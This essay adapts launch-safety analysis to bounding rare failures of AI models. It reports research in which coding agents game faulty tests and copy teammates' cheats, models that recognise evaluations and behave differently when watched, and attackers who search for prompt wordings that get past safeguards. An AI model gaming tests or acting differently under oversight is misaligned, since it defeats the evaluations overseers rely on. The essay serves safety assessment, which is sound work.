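Joint sampling doesn't help with a quantity whose value is unknown but the same on every flight, such as how strongly the air tends to pitch the vehicle up or down. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this value is bad enough to make 2% of flights fail, and otherwise none fail. A simulation that draws a new value for each run will average 2 failures per 1,000 flights, but the real rate is either 0 or 20 per 1,000. Hanson and Beard advise engineers to remove such quantities from the random draws and test them one at a time, because the design should still work if a quantity it is sensitive to has a bad value.

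### Many answers to one prompt

Counting failures relies on the same cancellation. An average over many runs is precise because lucky and unlucky runs offset each other, but answers to the same prompt tend to fail together. Sampling 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts produces a million answers, but they give much less information about the failure rate than one answer to each of a million different prompts.

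Let ρ now be the correlation between answers to the same prompt. At zero, a failure on one attempt gives no information about the next. At one, all the answers to a prompt succeed or all of them fail. With m answers per prompt and N answers in total, the equivalent number of independent answers is

N(effective) = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, the million answers are equivalent to 1,000,000 / 50.5, or about 20,000, independent answers. A test with no failures would then give a 90% upper limit of about 1 in 8,600, fifty times higher than the 1 in 430,000 for a million independent answers.

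A simple case gives the same result. Suppose a few prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, which makes ρ about 0.5. Sampling 100 answers per prompt would almost certainly expose any bad prompts in the test. A clean result therefore means none of the 10,000 tested prompts was bad, so with 90% confidence, fewer than 2.3 in 10,000 of all prompts are bad. Since bad prompts fail half the time, the overall failure rate is below 1.15 in 10,000, or about 1 in 8,700.

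At this correlation, most of the extra answers add little information. Ten answers per prompt would provide about as much information as 18,000 independent answers, with a tenth of the compute. Even an unlimited number of answers to the same 10,000 prompts would provide only as much as 20,000 independent answers.

The developer also has to know ρ, but can't estimate it from a test without failures, because ρ describes how failures cluster. More common failures might give an estimate, but rare ones may cluster differently. It is safer to assume that ρ is 1 and count prompts rather than answers. It is better still to ask a million different prompts once each, provided they really are different. If a model wrote them as 100 variations on each of 10,000 requests, answers to variations on the same request would probably be correlated too, and the same formula would apply with requests in place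 of prompts.

### One flaw in every copy

Two rocket engines of the same design differ slightly because the factory built them separately. All copies of a language model contain the same learned numbers, so if one copy reliably answers a question wrongly, the others will too.

Dependence between failures doesn't invalidate a limit on the average failure rate, provided the tester draws fresh prompts from real use, but it does change how evenly the failures occur. If the invented assistant averages ten severe failures a month and they are independent, it will have more than 20 in only about one month in 600. But suppose the assistant always gives a wrong answer about one particular medicine, and nobody asks about that medicine until a recall makes the news. If this happens once every 100 months and 1,000 parents ask each time, the average is still ten a month, but all 1,000 failures come in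 the same month. A test based on an ordinary month's prompts would contain none of them.

Shared flaws also weaken the safeguard of having another copy of the assistant check each answer. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 times and the checker misses one dangerous answer in 10,000. If the two errors are independent, one dangerous answer in 100 million gets through, which is the permitted rate. But suppose 1% of the dangerous answers come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares. All of those get through, so the rate is at least 1 in a million, or 1,000 severe failures a month. A checker from another company would help, but perhaps less than hoped. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable.

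Their own experiments address a related question: how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is random. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. If the right dose is 5 ml and the model's answers average 5.5 ml with a standard deviation of 1 ml, the squared bias is 0.25 and the variance is 1, so 80% of the squared error is random. Averaging 16 answers would reduce the variance to about 0.06 but leave the squared bias at 0.25. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change.

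The random share of the error grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning, but the random share was also larger in longer attempts at the same question. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, although that trend was noisy.

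The value of repeated samples depends on how much of the error is random. For a rare failure with a yes-or-no verdict, the within-prompt correlation ρ is approximately one minus the random share of the error. When nearly all the error is random, ρ is close to zero and repeated answers to a prompt are almost as informative as answers to new prompts, but when the error is mostly systematic, repeated answers add little after the first.

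The results therefore give some reason to hope that failures on long tasks will behave more like rocket noise. But the tests measured common errors on tasks that mostly had clear right answers, and a rare dangerous answer may be much more systematic. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers train a model towards the wrong goal, systematic error could dominate as the model improves. Averaging is also often impractical for agents, because an agent that has deleted a database can't go back and take 15 more samples.

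### Agents that copy one another

Testing agents one at a time measures how often failures start. Agents that work together can also pick up failures from each other.

Vaid studied this with programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions told agents not to write special code for the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if its program passed the faulty test, for example by returning the expected wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could read a file with their teammates' earlier code. These results are all for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

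| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Cheating also started without an example to copy. In new teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which explained that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record did.

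The effect varied between models. With one accepted cheat in view, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view. If those runs were independent, the 90% upper limit on Opus's cheating rate would be 2.7%. But they may have been six attempts at each of 14 problems, as in most of the experiments. If attempts at the same problem always gave the same result, the 84 runs would be equivalent to only 14 independent ones by the formula for clustered samples, and the limit would be about 15%.

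Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nobody marked any code as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Two problems with such different results are too few to estimate how far cheating would spread in a typical project, even with thousands of agents.

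Contagion can raise the average number of failures as well as the spread. Suppose a single agent cheats once in 1,000 tasks, and 16 agents work as a team. The chance that at least one starts cheating is about 1.6%, and without contagion the team would average 0.016 cheats per task. If 94% of the other 15 agents copy the first cheat, the average rises to 0.24, fifteen times as high. A developer who tested agents separately and multiplied by 16 would fail to predict nearly all of these cheats.

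The remedy is to test whole teams with the same shared files and messages they will have in use. This is expensive because a clean run of 256 agents counts as one run in the formula, not 256. Prevention may be cheaper. Vaid suggests using hidden tests before accepting any code and making sure warnings arrive early. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents copied an unmarked cheat, but 82% still copied one recorded as accepted.

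### Turns that depend on earlier turns

Even a single assistant's earlier answers can affect its later ones. If a parent writes that a child weighs 40 pounds (18 kg) and the assistant reads this as 40 kg, every dose it suggests in the rest of the conversation may be too large. A test made only of opening questions would never include a conversation that already contained this mistake.

Even if the answers in a conversation affect each other, the chance of at least one failure in ten answers can't exceed the sum of the ten separate chances. The figure of 1 in 10 million for a ten-answer conversation therefore still holds as an upper limit. But the rate for the tenth answer must come from realistic conversations with nine earlier answers. Using the rate for opening questions instead could make the limit much too low.

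Vaid's experiments show that seeing an accepted cheat can make an agent much more likely to cheat later in the same conversation. Some agents saw such a cheat on one problem and then received a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Starting a new conversation may therefore be an easy precaution, at least for this kind of failure.

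A more cautious calculation uses the worst case for every turn instead of the average. If a conversation that has been safe so far always has at least probability p of staying safe for another turn, it has at least probability pᵏ of staying safe for k turns. This holds even if a user chooses each message after reading the last answer. But Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* that the result quickly becomes useless. With p at 95%, the guarantee falls to 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty. They derive better guarantees by assuming that safe conversations tend to stay well within safe territory, but someone has to test that assumption for a new model.

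A conversation can also fail as a whole, as it did when the agent copied a database and later published it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes conversations in which every exchange looks acceptable but the answers together break the rules, so the developer has to grade the whole conversation.

Testing whole conversations need not require more computing. To show that fewer than 1 in 10 million ten-answer conversations fail, a developer needs to test 23 million conversations, which contain the same total of 230 million answers as before. The harder part is producing realistic user replies.

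### Users who search for failures

The wind during a landing doesn't depend on where the rocket is weakest. However, some users search for a model's weakest part and can tell others when they find it, so the distribution of prompts depends on where the failures are.

Suppose one unusual wording always makes the invented assistant give dangerous instructions, but ordinary users would send it by chance only once in ten years. That wording would add almost nothing to the average failure rate, and even a test of a billion prompts would probably not include it. Then someone finds the wording and posts it online, and 10,000 people try it over the next month. The assistant now has 10,000 severe failures, a thousand times its limit, although neither the model nor its probability of failing on any given prompt has changed.

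An attacker may not need long to find a wording that works. If 1 in 100,000 variations of a forbidden request succeeds, a program that tries 1,000 an hour will find one after about 100 hours on average. Even harmless rewording can change a prompt's failure probability by orders of magnitude, so attackers have many variations worth trying. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences already in use. Newer models may resist better, but that result is so far from 1 in 100 million that an average failure rate over ordinary prompts gives no useful indication of what attackers can do.

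Against a determined attacker, the relevant number is the highest failure probability among all the prompts the attacker could send. Researchers can bound this probability for some narrowly defined sets of prompts. Liu and colleagues describe a formal guarantee that covers small changes to a reference prompt, up to five characters in their experiments. Even that limit allows a huge number of prompts, since a 100-character question has more than 500 quadrillion variants with exactly five characters replaced. But it excludes the same question asked in different words, and they acknowledge that real attacks change the meaning of a conversation.

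A developer can instead measure how much effort an attack takes. If experts spend 1,000 hours attacking the assistant and find nothing, and each hour has the same independent chance of success, the developer can be 90% confident that attackers like them would succeed less than once per 430 hours. This could be good evidence for a tool with 50 trusted users. But if 10,000 strangers each spend an hour attacking a public assistant, the same result is consistent with up to 23 successes. The experts' hours also aren't independent, because people on one team try similar ideas. The developer of a public assistant also needs to notice successful attacks quickly and block them before they spread.

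### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often distinguish tests from real use, as GPT-5.2 did in OpenAI's study of deployment simulation, so a model may behave differently because it is being tested. Rocket engineers don't have to worry about this when they simulate an engine.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested. They showed nine leading models about 1,000 records of conversations and tasks from 61 sources and asked whether each record came from a test. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records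 of agents using tools.

Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer models and tests. Their 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

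Their study also raises a problem for deployment simulation, which puts a new model's answer at the end of an old model's conversation. The model that wrote the original conversation affected how much the record looked like a test, even after up to nine of the last messages were replaced. Regenerating the last answer therefore leaves a trace of the old model, though the study doesn't show that this trace changes failure rates.

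These experiments asked models directly, which probably gives an upper limit on what they notice unprompted, assuming that they answer honestly. Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test can instead underestimate what the model notices. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished tests from ordinary conversations, with scores above 0.7 in the best layer of each network. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of honesty tests contained no sign of awareness. The internal signal also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test. Removing every run that mentions a test, as OpenAI did for Astra, is therefore only a partial remedy.

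A model's recognition that it is being tested affects the bound only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that behaviour changes little when reasoning models mention a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research by Aranguri and Bloom in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely. Both findings could be right, since the effect may depend on the model and the task.

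Two results from November 2026 suggest that it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts agents to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring their behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The comparison used a single task, and the author calls the results very tentative.

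A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correctly describing what the test measured improved its performance, and a wrong description reduced it. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

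An outsider often can't tell which way the error goes. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked inside the model and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit conversations, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because it decided the model mentioned being tested too often for the result to be useful.

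The effect on a bound can be severe. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and recognises a share a of the runs at random. Only the other runs provide evidence, so a clean test gives

P ≤ 2.3 / [(1 − a) · N]

If the model recognises 90% of the runs as tests, the developer needs 2.3 billion answers instead of 230 million. If it recognises all of them, no number of answers is enough. Recognition probably isn't random, either. An invented emergency is likely to look more like a test than a question about homework does, so the runs lost to recognition may be the ones the developer most needs.

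A developer can partly check for this by running the same prompts with and without a clear statement that they are a test, as peralice did. Similar failure rates would be reassuring. But a model might respond differently to a clear statement than to cues in the prompt that suggest a test. And if a failure is too rare to appear in either set, both rates will be zero.

### Use that changes because the model is new

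A new model can change what people ask, whereas a new rocket doesn't change the wind. If the assistant becomes better at reading medical records, patients will paste in longer ones. After a year of good answers, people may also stop checking them and ask questions they would once have taken to a doctor.

If the change only alters how common each kind of prompt is, there is a simple way to allow for it. Suppose no kind becomes more than w times as common as it was in the test. Then

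P(new) ≤ w · P(old)

because each prompt's contribution to the average grows by a factor of at most w. To protect against any kind of prompt becoming twice as common, the developer can test to a limit of 1 in 200 million, which takes 460 million answers without a failure. In OpenAI's study of four GPT-5 releases, changes in what people asked would have put the worst forecast off by a factor of about 2.5, so for routine updates a modest margin might be enough.

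A multiplier can't account for a kind of prompt that was missing from the test, such as photographs of medicine labels. If 1% of a billion new prompts a month include such a photograph, and the assistant dangerously misreads one in 10,000 of them, those misreadings alone cause 1,000 severe failures a month.

The developer could accept photographs from only a few users at first, as in any staged release. This works for a feature the developer can switch on and off. It is much harder when people start typing different questions, because there is no product change to release in stages. The developer can still compare each week's prompts with the test set and repeat the test when they differ, but by then people have already received answers to the new questions.

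### A bound for a stated set of prompts

A developer could reply that none of these problems makes the mathematics wrong. The developer need only claim, with 90% confidence, that this model with these settings fails less than once in 100 million answers, as judged by this grader, when prompts are drawn independently from a stated distribution. The claim does not cover users who send other prompts, just as a landing analysis for calm weather does not cover a hurricane.

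This reply is correct, and for some of the problems it is only a small concession. Drawing a fresh prompt for each run removes the correlation between repeated answers. Shared flaws don't affect an average over the stated prompts. If agents influence each other or later turns depend on earlier ones, the developer can define the distribution over whole teams or whole conversations.

The reply also applies to models that recognise tests, though less usefully. A model's probabilities depend only on its input and settings, so if the input in a test were identical to one in real use, including the instructions and everything the tools returned, the model could not behave differently. Evaluation awareness therefore indicates that the stated distribution differs from the real one in ways the model can detect, even if the developer can't.

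A bound over a stated distribution may not hold in real use, and how much this matters depends on who controls the inputs. The operator of a returning capsule can state a range of winds and delay the return until the winds are within it. Similarly, a company that uses a model to read its own standard insurance forms can reject any other input. For that company, a bound over the stated distribution may be nearly as good as a bound on real failures.

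The developer of a public assistant controls much less. A filter can enforce some of the stated conditions, such as a maximum prompt length or a list of allowed languages, but it can't ensure that prompts arrive in the stated proportions or that nobody is searching for the worst one. The developer could publish a separate bound for each kind of prompt, so that a pharmacy or a school could combine them in the proportions it expects. Each kind would need its own large sample, and the combined bound would still not apply to attackers, who choose the prompts within each kind that are most likely to cause a failure.

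## Failures the simulation does not contain

A landing footprint applies only to what engineers call normal flight, in which every part works. The wind may be strong and the thrust a little low, but the engine burns, the sensors give readings and the parachute opens.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires two further studies of failures. A malfunction analysis simulates where the vehicle would go after each foreseeable failure. A probability-of-failure analysis estimates the probability that the vehicle will fail and divides that probability among the phases of flight and the kinds of failure.

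### Breaking things on purpose

For a malfunction analysis, engineers take a simulated normal flight, introduce a fault such as a stuck nozzle, and follow the vehicle until it breaks up, hits the ground or reaches orbit. They do this for every foreseeable hardware and software failure in every period of the flight, because a nozzle that sticks after ten seconds endangers different people from one that sticks after two minutes. They also have to allow for the failure of any safety system that should end the flight.

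The expected harm from malfunctions is also a sum of probability times average casualties, taken over every failure in every period of the flight. If a rocket had a 5% chance of failing and a failure hurt 0.001 people on average, malfunctions would use up half the public limit. Making its normal landings more precise would hardly change that share.

The AI counterpart is a stress test. Suppose the invented assistant looks up doses in a medicines database, and the database returns an empty page for 1 prompt in 100,000. A test of a million ordinary prompts would include only about ten of these. The developer can instead disconnect the database and run 10,000 prompts. If the assistant makes up a dangerous dose for 1% of them, the failure rate from this cause is

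1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

or 100 severe failures a month, ten times the limit. The 10,000 runs would produce about 100 failures, enough for a fairly precise estimate, whereas ordinary sampling would produce one failure per 10 million prompts.

The first factor has to come from elsewhere, such as the database's own records. The test prompts should also resemble those people send during a real outage. If the database tends to fail when a recall makes the news and thousands of parents ask at once, a random sample of ordinary questions could give the wrong estimate.

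### Estimating a rocket's chance of failure

Engineers estimate a rocket's failure probability mainly from flight records. Once a vehicle has flown twice, the operator must account for all its past flights. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the operator must use the record of vehicles that were new in similar circumstances.

"Failure" here includes any anomaly on a successful flight that could have sent debris outside the normal area, on that flight or a future one.

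The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis* is draft guidance on which the agency invited comments in *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025). It advises operators to choose comparison vehicles by their design, how thoroughly their developers looked for hazards before flight, and the experience and safety practices of the organisations. It warns that a vehicle's actual reliability is typically far below its design target until the vehicle is very mature. One past criterion for classing a launch developer as experienced was having produced a vehicle that fails no more than 33% of the time.

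Operators can give each past flight a weight from 0, for no similarity, to 1, for full equivalence. For an invented example, suppose similar rockets have flown 40 times and failed eight times, and the new rocket has flown three times without failing. With a weight of 0.25, the 40 flights count as ten flights with two failures. Simply adding the records together gives

(2 + 0) / (10 + 3) = 15%

A weight of 1 would give 19%, and a weight of 0.05 would give 8%. The choice of weight matters, but all three estimates are more useful than the three successes alone, which are compatible with a failure probability up to 54% at 90% confidence.

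The weight given to past flights should fall after a major upgrade, such as a new type of engine or a much larger stage. A small change to the guidance software should not reduce it, and in most cases a repair after a crash should not either. The FAA allows an operator to give past flights less weight after a repair only if there is enough evidence that the repair works.

### Earlier models as flight history

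Before releasing a new AI model, a developer can estimate its failure rates from the records of earlier models in real use. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, the typical failure rate changed by a factor of about 1.5, but extremist answers became about five times as common. For a common failure, a cautious developer might therefore start with five times the old rate and correct that estimate as test results arrive.

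This is much weaker evidence about severe failures. Even the rarest failure measured in GPT-5.4 occurred at about 2,000 times the assistant's limit, and nobody knows whether much rarer failures change by similar factors.

Giving the previous assistant's record a weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that assistant gave 1 billion carefully checked answers without a severe failure. With a weight of 0.1, these count as 100 million answers, so the developer needs another 130 million from the new model to reach the 230 million required for 90% confidence. With a weight of 0.23, the developer needs no new answers, so a company eager to release its model would have a strong incentive to justify the higher weight.

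A rocket builder can move an engine from one vehicle to the next and know that the engine is the same. Training can change numbers throughout a network, so an AI developer usually can't point to a part that has stayed the same. For example, teaching an assistant to give shorter answers might also make it stop asking how much a child weighs.

New abilities weaken the comparison further. If the earlier model couldn't read photographs, its record contains no evidence of how often the new model will misread them. Users may also ask the new model different questions.

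### A correct footprint and a crashed capsule

NASA's Genesis mission collected solar wind particles and returned them to Utah in a capsule in September 2004. *Entry Dispersion Analysis for the Genesis Sample Return Capsule* (Desai and Cheatwood, 1999) had simulated 3,000 descents with 47 uncertain inputs. The three-sigma landing ellipse measured 47.8 km by 15.2 km and fitted inside the Utah military range.

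The parachutes depended on a switch that would close once the air was slowing the capsule at three times the acceleration of gravity (3 g). The switch would start the timers for a small parachute and then a large one, and a helicopter would catch the capsule in mid-air. The simulation varied the switch's trigger level by up to 10% above or below 3 g.

In the real Genesis capsule, the switch was upside down and could not close. *Entry, Descent, and Landing Operations Analysis for the Genesis Entry Capsule* (Desai and Lyons) describes how the team reran the simulation for a series of decision meetings in the last two days. The results met every requirement. The final ellipse, meant to contain 99% of landings, measured 41.9 km by 21.1 km. The capsule came down 8.3 km from its target, well inside the ellipse, and hit the desert at 311 km/h.

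The capsule landed inside the predicted ellipse, but the prediction assumed working parachutes and the parachutes failed, so the impact location can't confirm the parachute part of the simulation. Increasing the number of runs from 3,000 to three billion would not have revealed the fault, because the switch closed in every simulated run, at between 2.7 g and 3.3 g.

According to NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report*, the switches were upside down in the design drawings, and technicians installed them as drawn. The capsule had two avionics units, but both followed the same drawings. The design review, the verification of the switch and a separate "Red Team" review all missed the error.

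Engineers had planned to test the direction of the switch in a centrifuge, as they had for the earlier Stardust capsule. They replaced this test with a comparison of the Genesis and Stardust drawings. An electrical engineer who lacked the background to read complex mechanical drawings made the comparison and got it wrong. One line in two management briefings mentioned that a separate test was no longer needed. Managers assumed that another test would check the direction of the switch, but it checked only the electrical connection.

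All three checks relied on the belief that the Stardust design was already proven. According to NASA, the redesign had moved the switch to a different circuit card, but many engineers still thought this part of the design was unchanged. ASK Magazine (2013), a NASA publication, quotes a warning about the claim in proposals that "I don't have to test because it's heritage". The speaker objected that NASA rarely builds anything exactly the same way twice.

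### A lander that calculated it was underground

Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, crashed on Mars in October 2016. ESA's inspector general chaired the inquiry, and *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports its findings.

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, within the predicted range, and the lander began to swing. It briefly rotated too fast for its rotation sensor, which set a flag to show that it had reached its maximum reading. While the flag stayed on, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at that maximum rate, but it was swinging back and forth. By the end, the estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees.

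The radar then measured the distance to the ground, and the software converted it into an altitude:

altitude = distance × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the radar beam and the vertical. If θ is 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97, and a distance of 4 km becomes an altitude of about −3.9 km. With the lander apparently far underground, the software released the parachute, fired the engines for three seconds and switched them off. The lander was still 3.7 km up. It hit the surface at about 540 km/h.

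The software detected that the radar disagreed with its own estimates, but the designers had expected such a disagreement to come from a faulty radar. Since landing without the radar was impossible, they had programmed the software to use the radar anyway after a few seconds. The software had no check that the altitude was above zero.

ESA had relied on a Monte Carlo analysis that combined many separate models, which the inquiry called a state-of-the-art approach. But the parachute model left out the rapid changes in the parachute's open area at supersonic speeds, and the inquiry found that these alone could explain the excessive rotation. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the event with a more detailed model, many runs exceeded the sensor's limit. A cancelled drop test would not have revealed the problem either, because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound.

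The engineers also believed that the flag would stay on for only 15 milliseconds. It stayed on much longer, and nobody had measured how long it stayed on when the sensor was delivered. At an illustrative rate of 180 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds would add an error of less than 3 degrees, while a full second would add 180. According to the inquiry, the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, and the other faults would probably never have been found. A successful landing would then have been misleading evidence for the parachute model.

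### Omitted failures and ranges that are too narrow

The upside-down switch and the parachute's changing area were missing from the simulations. A different mistake is to include an input but let it vary too little. Schiaparelli's model included the angle at which the parachute pulled on the lander, but the real angle varied far more than the simulations predicted.

The second mistake can be large even when the model is otherwise right. If an input is normally distributed and engineers enter half its true standard deviation, their "three-sigma" limits are only 1.5 true standard deviations from the mean, and about 13% of values will fall outside them, fifty times the expected 0.27%.

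Better measurements or a wider range can correct this, but they would not have helped with Genesis unless the engineers had tried absurd values. In the design study, the capsule's peak deceleration was about 27 g, so a simulated switch would have failed to close only if the trigger level were nine times too high. It would have been much easier to ask what would happen if the switch never closed, and then what could cause that.

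The Schiaparelli inquiry recommends that engineers change each important input in turn, find its worst plausible value, and simulate the worst values together. This worst-case analysis doesn't produce a probability, so exaggerating an input can't lower the computed risk.

An AI developer can test too narrow a range of conditions or leave a failure out of the simulation entirely. If the assistant's test includes conversations of up to 20 messages and some users send 200, longer test conversations would help. But if the simulated medicines database always works, longer conversations won't show what the assistant does when the database fails.

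### Listing what could go wrong

Someone has to think of a failure before anyone can stress-test it. When other safety measures don't reduce the risk enough, US launch rules require operators to identify every reasonably foreseeable hazard. The rules list possible sources, including software, weather, human factors, poor procedures, connections between systems and the reuse of components. A reviewer looking for hazards from reused components might have asked to see the Genesis centrifuge test.

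Probabilistic risk assessment adds numbers to such a list. Engineers have long used it for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. They break an accident into steps and multiply the probability of each step, given the ones before it. For the assistant, one sequence might be:

- a user sends a blurred photograph of a medicine label (1 prompt in 1,000)
- the assistant misreads the strength (1 in 100 of those)
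- it gives a dangerous dose without asking the user to confirm the strength (1 in 10 of those)

The product is 1 in a million, or 1,000 severe failures a month. One possible remedy is to always ask for confirmation, which would remove the last step.

In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a version of this method for general-purpose AI. Assessors go through a system's abilities, knowledge and available actions, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands and record their evidence and assumptions. This should reveal more than whichever tests a company happened to have, but many of the probabilities will still come from expert judgement.

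The FAA's draft guidance allows operators to build up a failure probability from separate parts only if they show that the result is consistent with flight history. The assistant's developer has no history of rare disasters to compare with, but could at least check the early steps, such as how often people send blurred photographs and how often the assistant misreads them.

Incident records help fill gaps in the list, but they are a poor guide to rates. A developer should also record near misses, as rocket operators do. An agent that tries to delete a customer's files and fails only because it lacks permission has revealed a fault, even though it caused no damage.

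Rocket operators must compare the data from each flight with their assumptions and resolve any inconsistency before the next flight. An AI assistant may answer its next prompt a millisecond after the last one, which leaves no natural pause to investigate, so its developer would have to decide in advance which events should switch off a feature or stop the service.

No list of possible failures will be complete, and such a list is much easier to write after a crash than before one. After the Genesis capsule crashed, investigators listed at least 13 ways its avionics could have failed, and the upside-down switch was the first on the list.

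### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as their main example. They point out that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or someone could make an arithmetical mistake. The overall probability of a failure is therefore

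P = P(failure | sound) · P(sound) + P(failure | flawed) · P(flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the assistant's failure rate at 1 in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and if it is, the assistant fails once in 1,000 answers. Then

P ≈ 1/1,000,000,000 + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in a million

The total is 1,000 times the calculated rate and 100 times the assistant's limit. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so even if further testing reduced the calculated rate to 1 in a trillion, the total would fall by only about 0.1%.

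An obvious objection is that the last two numbers are guesses, so 1 in a million has no better foundation than 1 in a billion. As a criticism of the exact figure, this is right. But ignoring the second term also amounts to a guess, namely that the analysis can't be seriously wrong. It is more useful to see how much the result depends on the guesses:

| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Failure rate if it is flawed | Average severe failures a month |
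|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.1 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 million | 6 |

The assistant would still exceed its limit of ten even if either of the original guesses were 100 times too high. The last two rows show that a 5% chance of a flaw in the analysis would be tolerable if there were good independent reasons to think that the assistant would fail only once in 10 million answers even if the analysis were wrong.

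A model can be safe even if its analysis is flawed, so the second number should be the failure rate that a sensible person would expect without the analysis. The record of earlier models is one source for that rate, but it has to be independent. If the same grader checked the old answers and the new ones, it could miss the same kind of failure in both and make both look safe.

Past forecasts can also give some basis for estimating the chance of a flaw. One of OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, the one for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. Twenty forecasts from one company are a small sample, but they make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error look optimistic.

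The average of 1,000 failures a month is also easy to misread. In the first row of the table, there is a 99.9% chance that the assistant causes about one severe failure a month and a 0.1% chance that it causes a million. A developer with a working grader would probably notice the second case within hours, after releasing the assistant to only a few users. Early detection doesn't help when the first failure would itself be a catastrophe, so the argument applies fully in those cases.

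A second analysis could reduce the chance of a flaw, but the second team would need its own prompts, grader and assumptions. Otherwise it could share the first team's mistakes, as the Genesis reviewers did.

### A checklist for an AI safety claim

The US launch rules are also meant to help other people find mistakes. Operators must describe their methods in enough detail for the FAA to assess them, and the FAA's *Describing Flight Safety Analysis Methods* (2024) explains what the description should contain. The table adapts these requirements to the assistant.

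| What the launch rules require | What the assistant's developer could provide |
|---|---|
| The scientific principles and statistical methods | The source of the prompts, the sampling method, the model's settings and the formula for the limit |
| All assumptions, with reasons | Why the test draws are independent, why future users will ask similar questions, and why the model behaves the same way in tests |
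| The basis for the stated level of fidelity, or closeness to reality | Forecasts for earlier models next to their real failure rates |
| Evidence of verification and validation | Logs of the test, and doctors' checks of the grader |
| How closely past benchmarks match the planned operation | The languages, features and kinds of user in the comparison data |
| The extent to which the analysis includes safety measures | Failure rates with the filters on, with them off, and during an outage |
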